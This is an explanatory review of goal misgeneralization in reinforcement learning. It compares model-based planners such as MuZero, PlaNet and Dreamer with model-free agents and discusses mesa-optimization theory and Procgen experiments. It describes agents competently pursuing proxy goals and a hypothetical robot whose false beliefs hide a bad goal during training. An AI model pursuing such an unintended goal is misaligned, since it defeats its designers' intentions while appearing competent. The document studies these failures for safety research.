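# Goal misgeneralization and adaptation in model-based planners and model-free policies

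## Two kinds of agent, and two ways to fail in new conditions

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a board game, a video game or a simulated robot body, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers build two broad kinds of agent. One learns directly which actions earn reward. The other learns to predict what its actions will lead to and uses the predictions to plan. Theorists have argued that the second kind should keep to a single goal more steadily when conditions change after training. A maze example can introduce the few terms needed to understand and test this claim.

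### A maze and the words for it

A robot stands at the entrance of a maze with two routes. The left door leads to room A, then to a room with a small charger. The right door leads to room B, then room C, then a room with a large charger. A run ends when the robot reaches either charger.

A state is the situation the agent is in, which here is the room. An action is a move it can make. The reward is the number that follows each move: 1 for reaching the small charger, 2 for the large one, and 0 for everything else. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. In real environments, the agent can rarely observe its state directly. A camera image shows only part of the world, so the agent has to build an internal state from what it has observed so far. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the resulting loop, in which the agent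 feeds its internal state to the policy, the policy picks an action, the environment sends back an observation, and the agent updates its internal state.

Most agents also weigh rewards by how soon they come. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward for every step of delay, so that the total (the return) is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the left route is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the right route 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so the robot should go right. With γ = 0.4, the routes are worth 0.4 and 0.32, so it should go left, even though the chargers are the same. The discount factor is therefore part of the goal. In practice, designers set it close to 1. At 0.997, a common choice, a reward about 230 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one.

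A value function gives the return an agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy. For a robot that always takes the right-hand route (γ = 0.9), the value of the entrance is 1.62, of room B 1.8 and of room C 2. The reward for entering room B is 0, but the room's value is 1.8. Much of reinforcement learning consists of estimating values from rewards. An action-value function, written Q, gives the expected return for each pair of state and action. For this robot, Q(entrance, left) is 0.9 and Q(entrance, right) is 1.62.

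### Learning with and without a model

A model-free agent learns a policy or action values directly from experience, and no explicit component of it predicts what its actions will do. Q-learning is the classic example. After each move from state S by action A, with reward R and next state S′, the agent corrects one entry in its table. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, write the correction as

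Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

where α sets the size of the step. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. Suppose that all entries start at zero, that α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and that the robot happens to take the right-hand route three times running. The first run changes only the entry for the last move, from room C, which rises to 1. On the second run the entry for room B rises to 0.45. Only on the third does Q(entrance, right) leave zero, at about 0.20. News of the charger travels backwards through the maze one room per run.

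Actor-critic methods learn two functions, a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic). If the critic values the entrance at 1.2 and the robot then goes right and earns a return of 1.62, the update makes "right" more probable because the return exceeded the estimate. If the robot goes left and earns 0.9, the update makes "left" less probable. PPO, an actor-critic algorithm, is the usual model-free baseline in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks replace the tables. "Model-free" describes only the design, and a network trained this way may still learn to compute something like a plan internally. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) investigates this possibility.

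A model-based agent learns a world model and uses it to plan. The world model has a transition part, which predicts the next state from a state and an action, and usually a reward model, which predicts the reward. In the maze these would be two short tables, one with entries such as "right from the entrance leads to B" and the other with entries such as "the large charger gives a reward of 2". An agent with both tables can work out that the right-hand route is worth 1.62 without walking it from end to end.

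Agents can plan at decision time or during training. An agent that plans at decision time searches over simulated action sequences when it has to act. Planning during training, often called background planning, uses simulated experience or search results to improve a policy or value function that the agent can then use without search. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names quick adaptation as a key advantage of decision-time planning if the model is accurate. The evidence on overall performance is mixed. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two styles in domains that call for fast responses. Classical forms of decision-time planning did worse than background planning, but modern forms did as well or better, including when the agent had to transfer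 what it had learned to another task.

### Three agents that plan

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, an agent that plans only when it acts. From camera images it learns an encoder, which compresses what the agent has seen into a compact "latent" state, together with a transition model and a reward model that both work on such states. At every decision it draws 1,000 random sequences of 12 actions, simulates each one with the transition model, and adds up the rewards that the reward model predicts. It keeps the best 100, shifts its sampling distribution towards them and draws again, for ten rounds in all, or about 10,000 simulated futures per decision. Then it executes the first action of the resulting plan, takes in a new image and plans again from scratch. PlaNet has no policy network or value function, so only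 the reward model represents its goal, and the transition model in principle does not depend on the task. Rewards beyond the 12th simulated action have no influence on the choice, though each action repeats for two to eight frames, which stretches the horizon somewhat. After 500 episodes, PlaNet performed about as well on five of six simulated control tasks as D4PG, a strong model-free agent, did after 100,000.

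Dreamer uses the same kind of world model as PlaNet but drops the search. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) describes the original version, which alternates between fitting the world model to stored experience, training an actor and a critic on trajectories that the model generates, and sending the actor into the real environment to gather more experience. The simulated trajectories start from states the agent has visited and run for a fixed number of steps. The reward model predicts the rewards along the way, and the critic estimates the rewards beyond the last step, which PlaNet ignores. On 20 visual control tasks, Dreamer averaged 823 points after five million steps, against 332 for PlaNet. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduces the third version, DreamerV3, which simulates 16 steps ahead and handles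 more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses it as the representative agent of its type. DreamerV3 acts by sampling from the actor, without planning ahead. Training therefore passes Dreamer's goal from the reward model to the critic and then to the actor, and only the actor's version directly determines what the agent does.

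MuZero plans at both times. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions. One turns past observations into a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The third reads off from any hidden state a policy (which moves look promising) and a value. Before each move MuZero grows a tree of possible futures, with 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari video games. Each simulation walks down the tree by taking, at every node, the action with the highest score

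Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average return that earlier simulations found after that action, P is the learned policy's probability for it, N is the number of visits, and c is a number close to 1.25. The second term steers the search towards moves the policy favours, and fades as the search tries them. At the edge of the tree, the simulation adds one new node, predicts its value, and passes the predicted rewards plus that value back up the path. MuZero then picks its move in proportion to the visit counts at the root. Training moves the policy towards those visit counts, the value towards the returns that followed, and the reward prediction towards the rewards the agent received. The goal is therefore represented in the predicted rewards, the value function and the policy. The hidden state has to support only those three predictions, a property known as value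 equivalence. The policy also learns much of what the search finds. In Atari, MuZero played well with a single simulation per move, which amounts to no search.

Knowing that an agent is model-based is not enough to tell how its goal affects its behaviour, because such agents store their goals in different places. If an engineer replaced each trained agent's reward model with one for another task and changed nothing else, PlaNet would act on the new rewards at its next decision. It would do so competently if its transition model were accurate in the regions the new task visits. The model may not be accurate there, since the agent gathered its data while pursuing the old task. Dreamer would behave as before until its actor was trained further inside the world model. MuZero would change only partly, because its search would count the new rewards inside the tree, but the values at the tree's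 leaves and the policy guiding the simulations would still reflect the old task. In chess or Go, where the only reward comes at the end of the game, nearly all of the goal is in the value function and policy, so MuZero's behaviour might hardly change.

### Incompetence and the wrong goal

All of these agents learn under one set of conditions and then act under others. A distribution shift is a difference between training and testing conditions, such as new levels of a game, a changed camera angle, or an object in an unfamiliar spot. After a shift, an agent can fail in two different ways.

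In a capability failure, an agent behaves incompetently, as when a robot drives into walls or turns in circles. In goal misgeneralization, the agent competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Reaching the end of the level was a proxy goal, one that coincides with the intended goal in training but can lead to different behaviour afterwards.

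*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single environment. The agent earns reward by visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which differs from episode to episode, and it learns to follow an expert bot that knows the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they swapped the expert for a bot that always takes a wrong order, the agent still steered round the obstacles and followed the bot, collecting repeated penalties even though it could observe them. It scored well below an agent that did nothing. Safety researchers worry more about this competent failure because an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can produce worse outcomes than a clumsy one.

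Telling the two failures apart requires a definition that someone can check, and the two groups define goal misgeneralization differently. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path through the test environment: either the agent is pursuing some reward function from a range of candidates, or it is a "device", a fixed mapping from situations to actions with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the test reward is low and the paths are, on average, more probable under the goal-seeking explanation. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must have been capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would bring it out. Suppose an agent competently heads for the wrong room because it cannot open the door to the right one. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues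 would call it a capability failure. The extra condition seems right if the aim is to separate what the agent pursues from what it can do, though "a little further tuning" is vague, and Shah and colleagues present their account of capability as provisional. Their definition concerns only behaviour and does not require an inner representation of a goal, so an agent with no reward model can also misgeneralize its goal.

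*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what the designers want, from goal misgeneralization, which can happen even when the objective is perfect. The coin game rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, and the agent failed because training never separated the coin from the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues list two preconditions for this kind of failure. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must track the reward in training but diverge from it in the test. Neither condition is rare. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt a proxy when it is easier to learn than the real goal, for instance because it depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback.

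For a planner, the two failures correspond roughly to the two parts of the world model. A robot with a faulty transition model bumps into things, while one with a faulty reward model travels smoothly to the wrong room. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) concludes that if the reward model has a systematic bias, a better transition model can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently for the wrong goal. So a planner's skill in new conditions is no evidence that it has the right goal.

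### Four questions for the experiments

Experiments on planners and model-free agents in changed conditions each address one of four questions. The questions are distinct in the maze, but discussions of "generalization" often conflate them.

1. Does the agent stay competent in new surroundings? Someone rearranges the corridors and leaves the large charger as the goal. The test is usually zero-shot, meaning that the agent gets no further training, and the measure is how much reward it still collects.
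2. Can the agent take up a new goal that it is given? The experimenter now wants the robot at the small charger and provides the means to learn this, such as a new reward function, a picture of the target or a spell of practice with the new rewards. What counts is adaptation, a change of behaviour to suit the changed reward, and how much new experience it takes.
3. Does the agent notice that a reward has changed? The large charger goes dead overnight and no signal announces it. The robot has to register that a reward it had learned to expect did not arrive, and then revise every stored quantity that depended on it. An agent that does very well when someone hands it a new goal may do badly here, because the handing-over spares it the work of detection.
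4. Did the agent learn the intended goal in the first place? Throughout training the large charger stood in the last room on the right, so "find the large charger" and "go to the last room on the right" earned identical rewards. Now the experimenter moves the charger. The score alone cannot answer this question, since a robot stuck in a corridor and a robot parked in the empty last room both collect nothing, and the experimenter has to look at where each one went.

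## Why planners are expected to pursue a goal coherently

The expectation that planners will pursue a goal coherently comes from theory. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers what would follow if training produced a system that runs its own search. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective the system represents explicitly. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal algorithm, not on the results it produces. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

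Training is an optimizer because it searches for network weights that earn more reward. If the resulting network also searches over moves or plans, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", below instead of above). The base objective is the reward that drives training. The mesa-objective is the standard the network uses to rank its own plans. No programmer chooses the mesa-objective, and training keeps whichever one happened to produce good scores.

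Suppose that every door in the training mazes is red. An agent that searches for doors and an agent that searches for red things then earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects they part ways, but each still travels reliably to its own target. The argument behind this expectation has three steps:

1. A system that searches keeps its objective apart from its knowledge of the world.
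2. In a new situation it computes its actions from that objective.
3. So its behaviour there should fit one goal, right or wrong.

On this view, an agent that does not search acts from a collection of habits, each tuned by training to the situations where it came up. In a new situation, nothing ensures that these habits serve the same goal.

Hubinger and colleagues give only a brief reason for expecting a mesa-optimizer to keep optimizing its objective after a distribution shift, which is that its behaviour "is directly computed according to" that objective. In a footnote, they say they are assuming that search gives enough structure for coherent objectives. They consider this assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such objectives.

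### Does a search keep its goal apart from its knowledge?

PlaNet separates its goal from its model of the world, at least by design: one component predicts states and another predicts rewards. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls goal-directedness "clean" when a system has something like a slot for the goal and the rest of the system would work with a different goal in it, and "messy" when goals and skills are tangled together. Which kind training produces matters a good deal. For example, John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes finding the search inside a trained network and swapping its target, which works only if the network has a separate target.

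One reason to doubt the separation between objectives and knowledge is that a useful objective already contains knowledge, as Hubinger and colleagues themselves point out. Evolution "trained" humans for reproductive success, but a child who cared only about that would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of having children twenty years later. A child who cares directly about pain doesn't need that calculation. Training may likewise build facts about what usually leads to reward into an agent's objective, and the pressure to do so grows as the environment becomes more complex.

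Steven Byrnes raises a different difficulty in *My AGI threat model* (2021), which considers a future AI built as a model-based agent with a learned value function. Such an agent can assign value only to concepts in its world model, just as a person can like football only after acquiring the concept of football. If those concepts change as the world model improves, the agent's values may change too.

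The first worry is less serious than it seems, because a search will pursue an objective full of proxies as steadily as it would have pursued the intended one. Proxies do make it less likely that the goal is the intended one. Byrnes's point is harder to answer. It matters little for an agent whose world model stays frozen after training, as in most zero-shot tests, but if an agent keeps learning, its goal can change along with its knowledge.

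### Does it compute its actions afresh?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that search copes with novelty because it has to find a good action only for the situation at hand, whereas habits have to be right in advance for every situation. They put this into a toy model. Suppose an environment comes in N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and training has a budget of P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. If training spends the whole budget on tuning habits, each kind of situation gets P/N bits. Alternatively, it can spend f(x) bits on building a learned search of strength x, which then supplies x bits in every situation it meets. The best x is the one that maximizes

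(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose training has P = 100 bits of optimization to allocate and, purely for illustration, that a search process contributing x bits in each situation uses f(x) = x²/2 of them. With one kind of situation, the best x is 1, and search contributes 1 bit of a total of 100.5. With ten kinds, the best x is 10. Search then uses 50 bits, which leaves 5 bits of tuning for each kind of situation, so the total for each is 15 bits, compared with 10 from habits alone. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model rests on questionable simplifications (habits that work in several situations at once would weaken it a lot), but it explains why they associate search with diverse environments.

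Real planners, though, compute only part of each decision afresh. Byrnes gives an example in the discussion under his post. Someone puts on their shoes because they picture themselves eating candy from the shop ten minutes later. After enough trips, they put the shoes on out of habit, because the brain has stored the judgement that good things follow. A value function stores judgements of this kind. Another participant imagines an agent that earns reward for being high up. The top of a slide has a high reward but a low value, since the agent will soon be at the bottom. If someone walls off the slide, the reward model is still correct, but the value function will be wrong until further learning corrects it.

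Byrnes responds that planning and stored judgement lie on a continuum. An agent therefore computes its actions from its objective to the extent that its search reaches the outcomes that matter. By that standard, PlaNet does so up to its planning horizon, and MuZero does so in part. Dreamer does not search when it acts, so the argument gives no more reason to expect coherence from it than from a model-free policy.

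### Does its behaviour fit one goal?

Rohin Shah, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), compares two tic-tac-toe programs. One searches the game tree for the best move, and the other looks up each move in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, but the table loses to almost anyone. Shah uses the example to argue that saying an agent has a goal means that we can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal.

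In this example, the searching program reads the rules before it moves, so it receives the new goal as an input. A program with the old rules fixed in its objective would instead skilfully make three in a row and lose. Its behaviour would be just as coherent, but it would be goal misgeneralization.

Matthew Barnett's *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020) disputes that coherent pursuit of a goal requires search. It describes a hypothetical spacecraft that learns to land on a pad between two flags, where the pad happens to be red throughout training. The agent learns three rules. If red ground is to the left, it fires the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%. If red ground is to the right, it does the reverse. If red ground is directly below, it fires both at 35%. Given a blue pad and a red crater, the spacecraft lands in the crater, competently pursuing the wrong goal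 with no search and no explicit objective.

Evan Hubinger replied in the comments that such an agent can be said to have a piecewise objective, with a switch that selects which piece applies. He also doubted that rules like these could yield capabilities robust enough to be dangerous, though he was "pretty uncertain." Barnett answered that an objective full of special cases explains nothing, since one could just as well say that a calculator maximizes the probability of printing whatever its code makes it print. Another commenter asked why humans evolved to search over actions if bundles of heuristics would have served equally well.

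Barnett is right that coherently pursuing the wrong goal does not prove that an agent is searching. The coin-game agent pursued the wrong goal coherently, and it is model-free. But a planner's behaviour should still fit its goal across a wider range of situations than a set of rules can cover. If there were a ridge between the lander and the red crater, for example, the three rules would fly the lander into it, while a planner with a decent model would go around.

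To test that claim, an experimenter must limit what counts as a goal, because any behaviour maximizes the objective "do exactly what this system does". *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes that a policy is goal-directed to the extent that it looks near-optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give reward in only a few states. *The behavioral selection model* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a looser notion. It defines a "motivation" as a pattern that favours actions expected to lead to some result. This notion is meant for predicting behaviour, and it doesn't imply that the system has a goal-like part inside it or a single coherent long-term goal.

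Search does not guarantee coherence either. Shah mentions an agent that searches through its actions for one whose name begins with the letter A. In his exchange with Barnett, Hubinger worried about an objective that changes in a feedback loop with the search it guides, which he thought humans might have. Neither case resembles the planners in current experiments, whose objectives change only through training.

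### Search that programmers wrote

The theory concerns search that training produces. In MuZero and PlaNet, programmers wrote the search, and training supplied only the learned parts it uses. Hubinger and colleagues discuss such systems under "hard-coded optimization" and expect a strong built-in search to reduce the pressure on the network to develop its own.

Hubinger and colleagues also think that training a reward model can help a planner learn the intended goal. Ordinary training evaluates a network by its actions, so it cannot distinguish two goals that lead to the same actions. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward is for the light. A network that maximizes presses behaves exactly like one that maximizes light. A reward model has to predict when reward arrives, so training it on predictions links the reward to the lamp rather than to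 the earlier press. If two features always occur at the same moment in the training data, however, the model can attach the reward to either, and Hubinger and colleagues accept that it remains underdetermined outside the training distribution.

Experiments on hand-written planners therefore assume the first step of the argument and test the other two. They can show whether a system with a separate objective and a working search behaves coherently in new conditions, and how much stored values or a poor world model reduce that coherence. They cannot show that training would produce a search in an ordinary network, or that such a search would have a cleanly separated objective. Other experiments provide some evidence that model-free networks learn to plan.

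If planners with a separate component built to represent the goal behave incoherently, a learned search that mixes the goal with other computations would probably be even less coherent, unless a weak world model caused the planners' failure. Coherent behavior in these planners would be much weaker evidence about learned search, because their programmers had already separated the goal from the rest of the system.

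### A corridor with a coin

A corridor has eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, and the agent starts in cell 5. In training the coin always lies in cell 10, the right end, and reaching it pays 1. The agent plans with a perfect transition model. Its reward model looks at two features of a cell, whether the coin is there and whether it is the right end, and predicts

w_coin × (coin here) + w_end × (right end here)

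In training, both features are present in cell 10 and absent everywhere else, so the data determine only that w_coin + w_end = 1. Weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.3 and 0.7 all fit perfectly.

At test time, the coin is in cell 2, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either the coin or the right end. The coin is three moves away and the end is five. With a discount of 0.9 per move, the planner compares 0.729 × w_coin with 0.590 × w_end. (The maze example left the first move undiscounted, but doing that here would scale both sides equally.) Since the weights sum to 1, the planner goes to the coin only if w_coin is above about 0.45.

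Something other than the data must determine the weights. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) calls the goals that fit an agent's training the "training-compatible goal set" and assumes for simplicity that training picks one at random. If w_coin were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the planner would fetch the coin about 55% of the time. But actual training has biases. Gradient descent from zero weights would split the credit equally between the coin and the end wall here, and the planner would fetch the coin. If the wall's signal were twice as strong as the coin's, four fifths of the credit would go to the wall and the planner would walk away from the coin.

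Training harder on the same corridor would not help. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent rewarded for collecting gold coins in a world where only coins are gold. However strongly training pushes for maximum reward, an agent that collects anything gold does just as well. He suggests changing the training instead, by adding a situation where gold cupcakes are easier to get than gold coins. In the corridor, one episode with the coin in cell 7 would be enough, because it would show that the coin alone gives a reward of 1, which forces w_end to 0.

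The planner is coherent whatever its weights. With w_coin = 0.4, for example, it goes to the coin from cell 3 or 4 and to the end from cell 5 or beyond. That single weight explains all of these runs, though someone who watched a few of them might think the planner had no fixed goal.

A better transition model does not change the planner's goal, because the weights belong to the reward model, but it can make the outcome worse, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns. In the corridor, suppose w_coin is 0.3 and the transition model is so poor that the agent in effect moves at random. From cell 5, the agent then reaches the coin before the right end with probability 5/8, since the chance of hitting one target first is proportional to the distance from the other. With a perfect transition model, it walks straight to the right end every time, and its success rate drops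 from 62.5% to zero.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a more insidious version, in which false beliefs hide a bad goal during training. Their example is a cleaning robot that aims to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and mistakenly predicts that the dirt it cleans up ceases to exist. The robot cleans well until its world model improves, then stops cleaning.

### Is having a goal the same as having a model?

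If the strongest form of the argument were right, "goal-directed" and "model-based" might mean the same thing. Adam Shimi raised this possibility on an AI safety forum in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* (2020), after reading the psychology chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook. Psychologists distinguish habits, which a stimulus triggers, from goal-directed behaviour, which depends on knowing what an action leads to and what the result is worth. The textbook matches habits to model-free learning and goal-directed behaviour to model-based learning, using a rat in a maze as its example. Shah's two tic-tac-toe programs seemed to Shimi to illustrate the same distinction.

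Shah disagreed with equating goal-directed agents with model-based ones. He accepted that model-based agents are typically goal-directed, since they search for trajectories that bring high reward, though less so if they fail to update their models when the environment changes. But he also saw goal-directed behaviour in strong model-free systems such as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. In his view, habit and goal-directedness lie on a continuum. Another example in the thread was a program that solves mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall. It reaches the exit of any simply connected maze, yet it is hard to find a model in it. Another commenter thought the question mixed two separate issues, because whether something is an agent depends on how well it can be described as one, not on the abstractions its programmers had in mind.

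Richens and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that takes a goal as input, and comes close enough to the best possible performance on a sufficiently varied set of goals, must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. This holds whatever the agent's design, so it makes the distinction between planners and model-free policies less sharp. The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Roughly, when an agent chooses between two goals whose chances depend on the same uncertain event, its choice reveals the probability it implicitly assigns to that event. The original result assumed that the agent observes its environment fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond that assumption and shows that less general agents also contain enough information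 to recover a model, using goals made up of only two subgoals.

The theorem does not justify Shimi's equation, because it covers agents that can do many things on request, whereas the coin-game agent learned to do only one. It also shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, which is possible without search or a separate objective. For experiments, the theorem mainly implies that comparing model-based and model-free agents means comparing their designs. Both kinds may have learned a lot about their environments, but they differ in whether a planner can access that knowledge and combine it with a goal.

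### Three predictions

The argument leads to three testable predictions. They don't cover whether an agent will detect a change in reward, because a planner with an outdated reward model will plan just as competently for the old reward.

Planners should adapt to a new goal faster than model-free agents. A planner that stores its goal separately from its knowledge has to relearn only the goal, while a model-free agent has to relearn its habits. This advantage should shrink as more of the old goal is built into value functions or into shortcuts that speed up search only for that goal. For example, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any target in a maze, but a chess program's method of scoring positions is much less useful if the new aim is to lose.

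Planners' performance should also fall more slowly than that of model-free policies as test conditions move away from training, because planners work out each action for the current situation. This depends on the world model staying accurate in the new conditions, and a learned world model is as exposed to distribution shift as a learned policy.

When planners go wrong, their errors should look like the pursuit of one wrong goal. An experimenter can test this by fitting a simple reward function to an agent's behaviour in some test situations and using it to predict the behaviour in others. For a planner in the corridor, the w_coin estimated from a few starting cells should predict its choices from the remaining cells. If each starting cell required a different w_coin, the planner would be failing in the way the theory expects a bundle of habits to fail.

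## The same goal in new surroundings

If the theory is right, a planner should lose less performance than a model-free agent when its surroundings change, as long as its world model stays accurate. The simplest test is to keep the goal and change the layout. In the maze example, the large charger is still worth 2, but the corridors are in different places.

Researchers often run this test on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. Each game can generate any number of levels, with different maps, backgrounds and object positions. The agent trains on a fixed set of levels, and the experimenters then score it on levels it has never played. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) call this procedural generalization in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. They tested changes in the reward itself separately, on a simulated robot arm.

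### MuZero and a matched Q-learning agent

Planners and model-free agents usually differ in much more than planning, so a gap between their scores is hard to interpret. Anand and colleagues got around this by turning MuZero into a nearly model-free agent. Their Q-learning agent has MuZero's code, its network architecture and its way of reusing stored experience. It acts by taking the action with the highest Q, apart from an occasional random move. It learns from the rewards of the next five steps plus the best Q after them, whereas MuZero also learns from the results of its search. To keep the network the same, they split Q into two predictions:

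Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′)

The first is the reward for the action, and the second is the value of the state it leads to. The agent therefore still predicts one step ahead, so "model-free" is a slight exaggeration.

They also built an agent halfway between the two, which learns by Q-learning without search but trains its model to predict five steps ahead, as MuZero does. Learning to predict can help a network learn features of the game that it would otherwise miss, even if the agent never plans with the predictions. The halfway agent's score includes that benefit, so any advantage MuZero has over it should come from search, through either better training or better choices during play.

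Every agent trained on 500 levels of each game, at the hard setting, for 30 million frames. The scores below are averages over the 16 games, scaled so that 0 is a fixed low reference score for each game and 1 is the highest possible score. The last column divides the score on new levels by the score on training levels.

| Agent | Training levels | New levels | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.51 | 0.36 | 71% |
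| Q-learning with a model | 0.60 | 0.45 | 75% |
| Q-learning with a model and image reconstruction | 0.66 | 0.54 | 82% |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 | 69% |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 | 76% |
| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.78 | 0.63 | 81% |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.79 | 0.64 | 81% |

On new levels, MuZero scored 0.14 higher than the plain Q-learning agent. Learning a model accounts for 0.09 of that difference, and search accounts for the other 0.05. Anand and colleagues ran only three to five training runs per agent, but the ranges for these three agents do not overlap, so the order is probably real. MuZero also did well compared with outside results. On new levels, PPO scored 0.22 and the best specialised model-free method scored 0.485, after 200 million frames each.

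MuZero scored far higher than the Q-learning agent on the training levels, but it also lost more when the levels changed, 0.22 compared with 0.15. The two agents kept about the same share of their training scores, and small differences between these shares mean little because they depend on where the scale puts its zero. MuZero played better on both sets of levels, but it did not hold up better when the levels changed, although the theory predicts that it should.

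The last three rows add self-supervised training objectives, which need no reward. With image reconstruction, the network learns to redraw the screen from its hidden state. With a contrastive loss, it learns to pick out the true future from a set of wrong ones. With self-prediction, it learns to predict its own future hidden states. These objectives gave a larger gain than search did. The Q-learning agent with a model and image reconstruction, which never searches, had a higher median score on new levels than plain MuZero, though its runs varied a lot (from 0.45 to 0.54).

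Anand and colleagues suggest that reconstruction helps MuZero, which already has a world model, because an agent in varied environments may struggle to learn even the task-relevant dynamics from reward alone. MuZero's model has to predict only rewards, values and policies. According to the value equivalence argument, that should be enough for planning. To check what the hidden state contained, they trained a separate decoder to draw the screen from it, without letting the decoder influence the agent. In Chaser, a Procgen game, plain MuZero's hidden state gave the character's exact position at the current moment but lost it when the model predicted ahead. With reconstruction, the model could follow the character over several steps.

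Searching with a poor model can lower an agent's score. In Chaser, the Q-learning agent with a model scored 0.68 on new levels and MuZero scored 0.24, but MuZero with the contrastive loss reached 0.89. In FruitBot, the Q-learning agent with a model scored 0.72, MuZero 0.31, and MuZero with reconstruction 0.57. Search helped a great deal in other games, such as Miner, where MuZero scored 0.59 and the Q-learning agent with a model scored 0.15. The average gain of 0.05 from search therefore combines large gains in some games with large losses in others.

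The number of training levels mattered more than any of these design choices. Plain MuZero scored about the same on its training levels whether it had 10 or an unlimited number (0.71 to 0.73). On new levels it scored 0.07 after training on 10 levels, 0.29 after 100, 0.50 after 500 and 0.68 with no limit. Self-supervision hardly helped with 10 levels, raising the score to 0.13 at best. With 100 levels, reconstruction raised the score from 0.29 to 0.47, and with unlimited levels from 0.68 to 0.93. Several of these figures come from a single training run, but the trend is far larger than the differences between runs elsewhere in the study. Since MuZero trained on 10 levels did well on those levels and poorly on new ones, its world model, or the value function and policy that guide its search, must have learned things that hold only for those 10.

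### Where the search does its work

MuZero uses search to produce the targets that the policy learns from, to pick the moves that generate training data, and to pick moves when the agent is tested. The Procgen comparison does not separate these three uses. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues had already done so in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) by switching off one use at a time in eight environments: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a toy version of Pacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three simulated control tasks. They scaled scores so that a randomly initialized policy gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

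| Search builds the training targets | Search picks moves in training | Search picks moves in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7% |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

("No" in the first column means that the agent looked only one step ahead when it computed its targets.)

Search helps mostly during training. An agent that used search throughout training and then acted from its policy alone reached about 90% of the full score. Search at test time added little in most environments and was crucial only in Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a double pendulum. Trees only two steps deep gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Giving the trained agents far more search than they had trained with (625 simulations per move) lowered the median score by 4.7 points, possibly because errors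 in the model add up.

A more recent ablation supports the same conclusion about training. *PriorZero* (2026) describes an agent for text-adventure games that combines a language model's suggestions with a world model and tree search. After testing the agent without search, its developers concluded that search was essential because it supplies improved policy targets that stabilize learning when rewards are rare.

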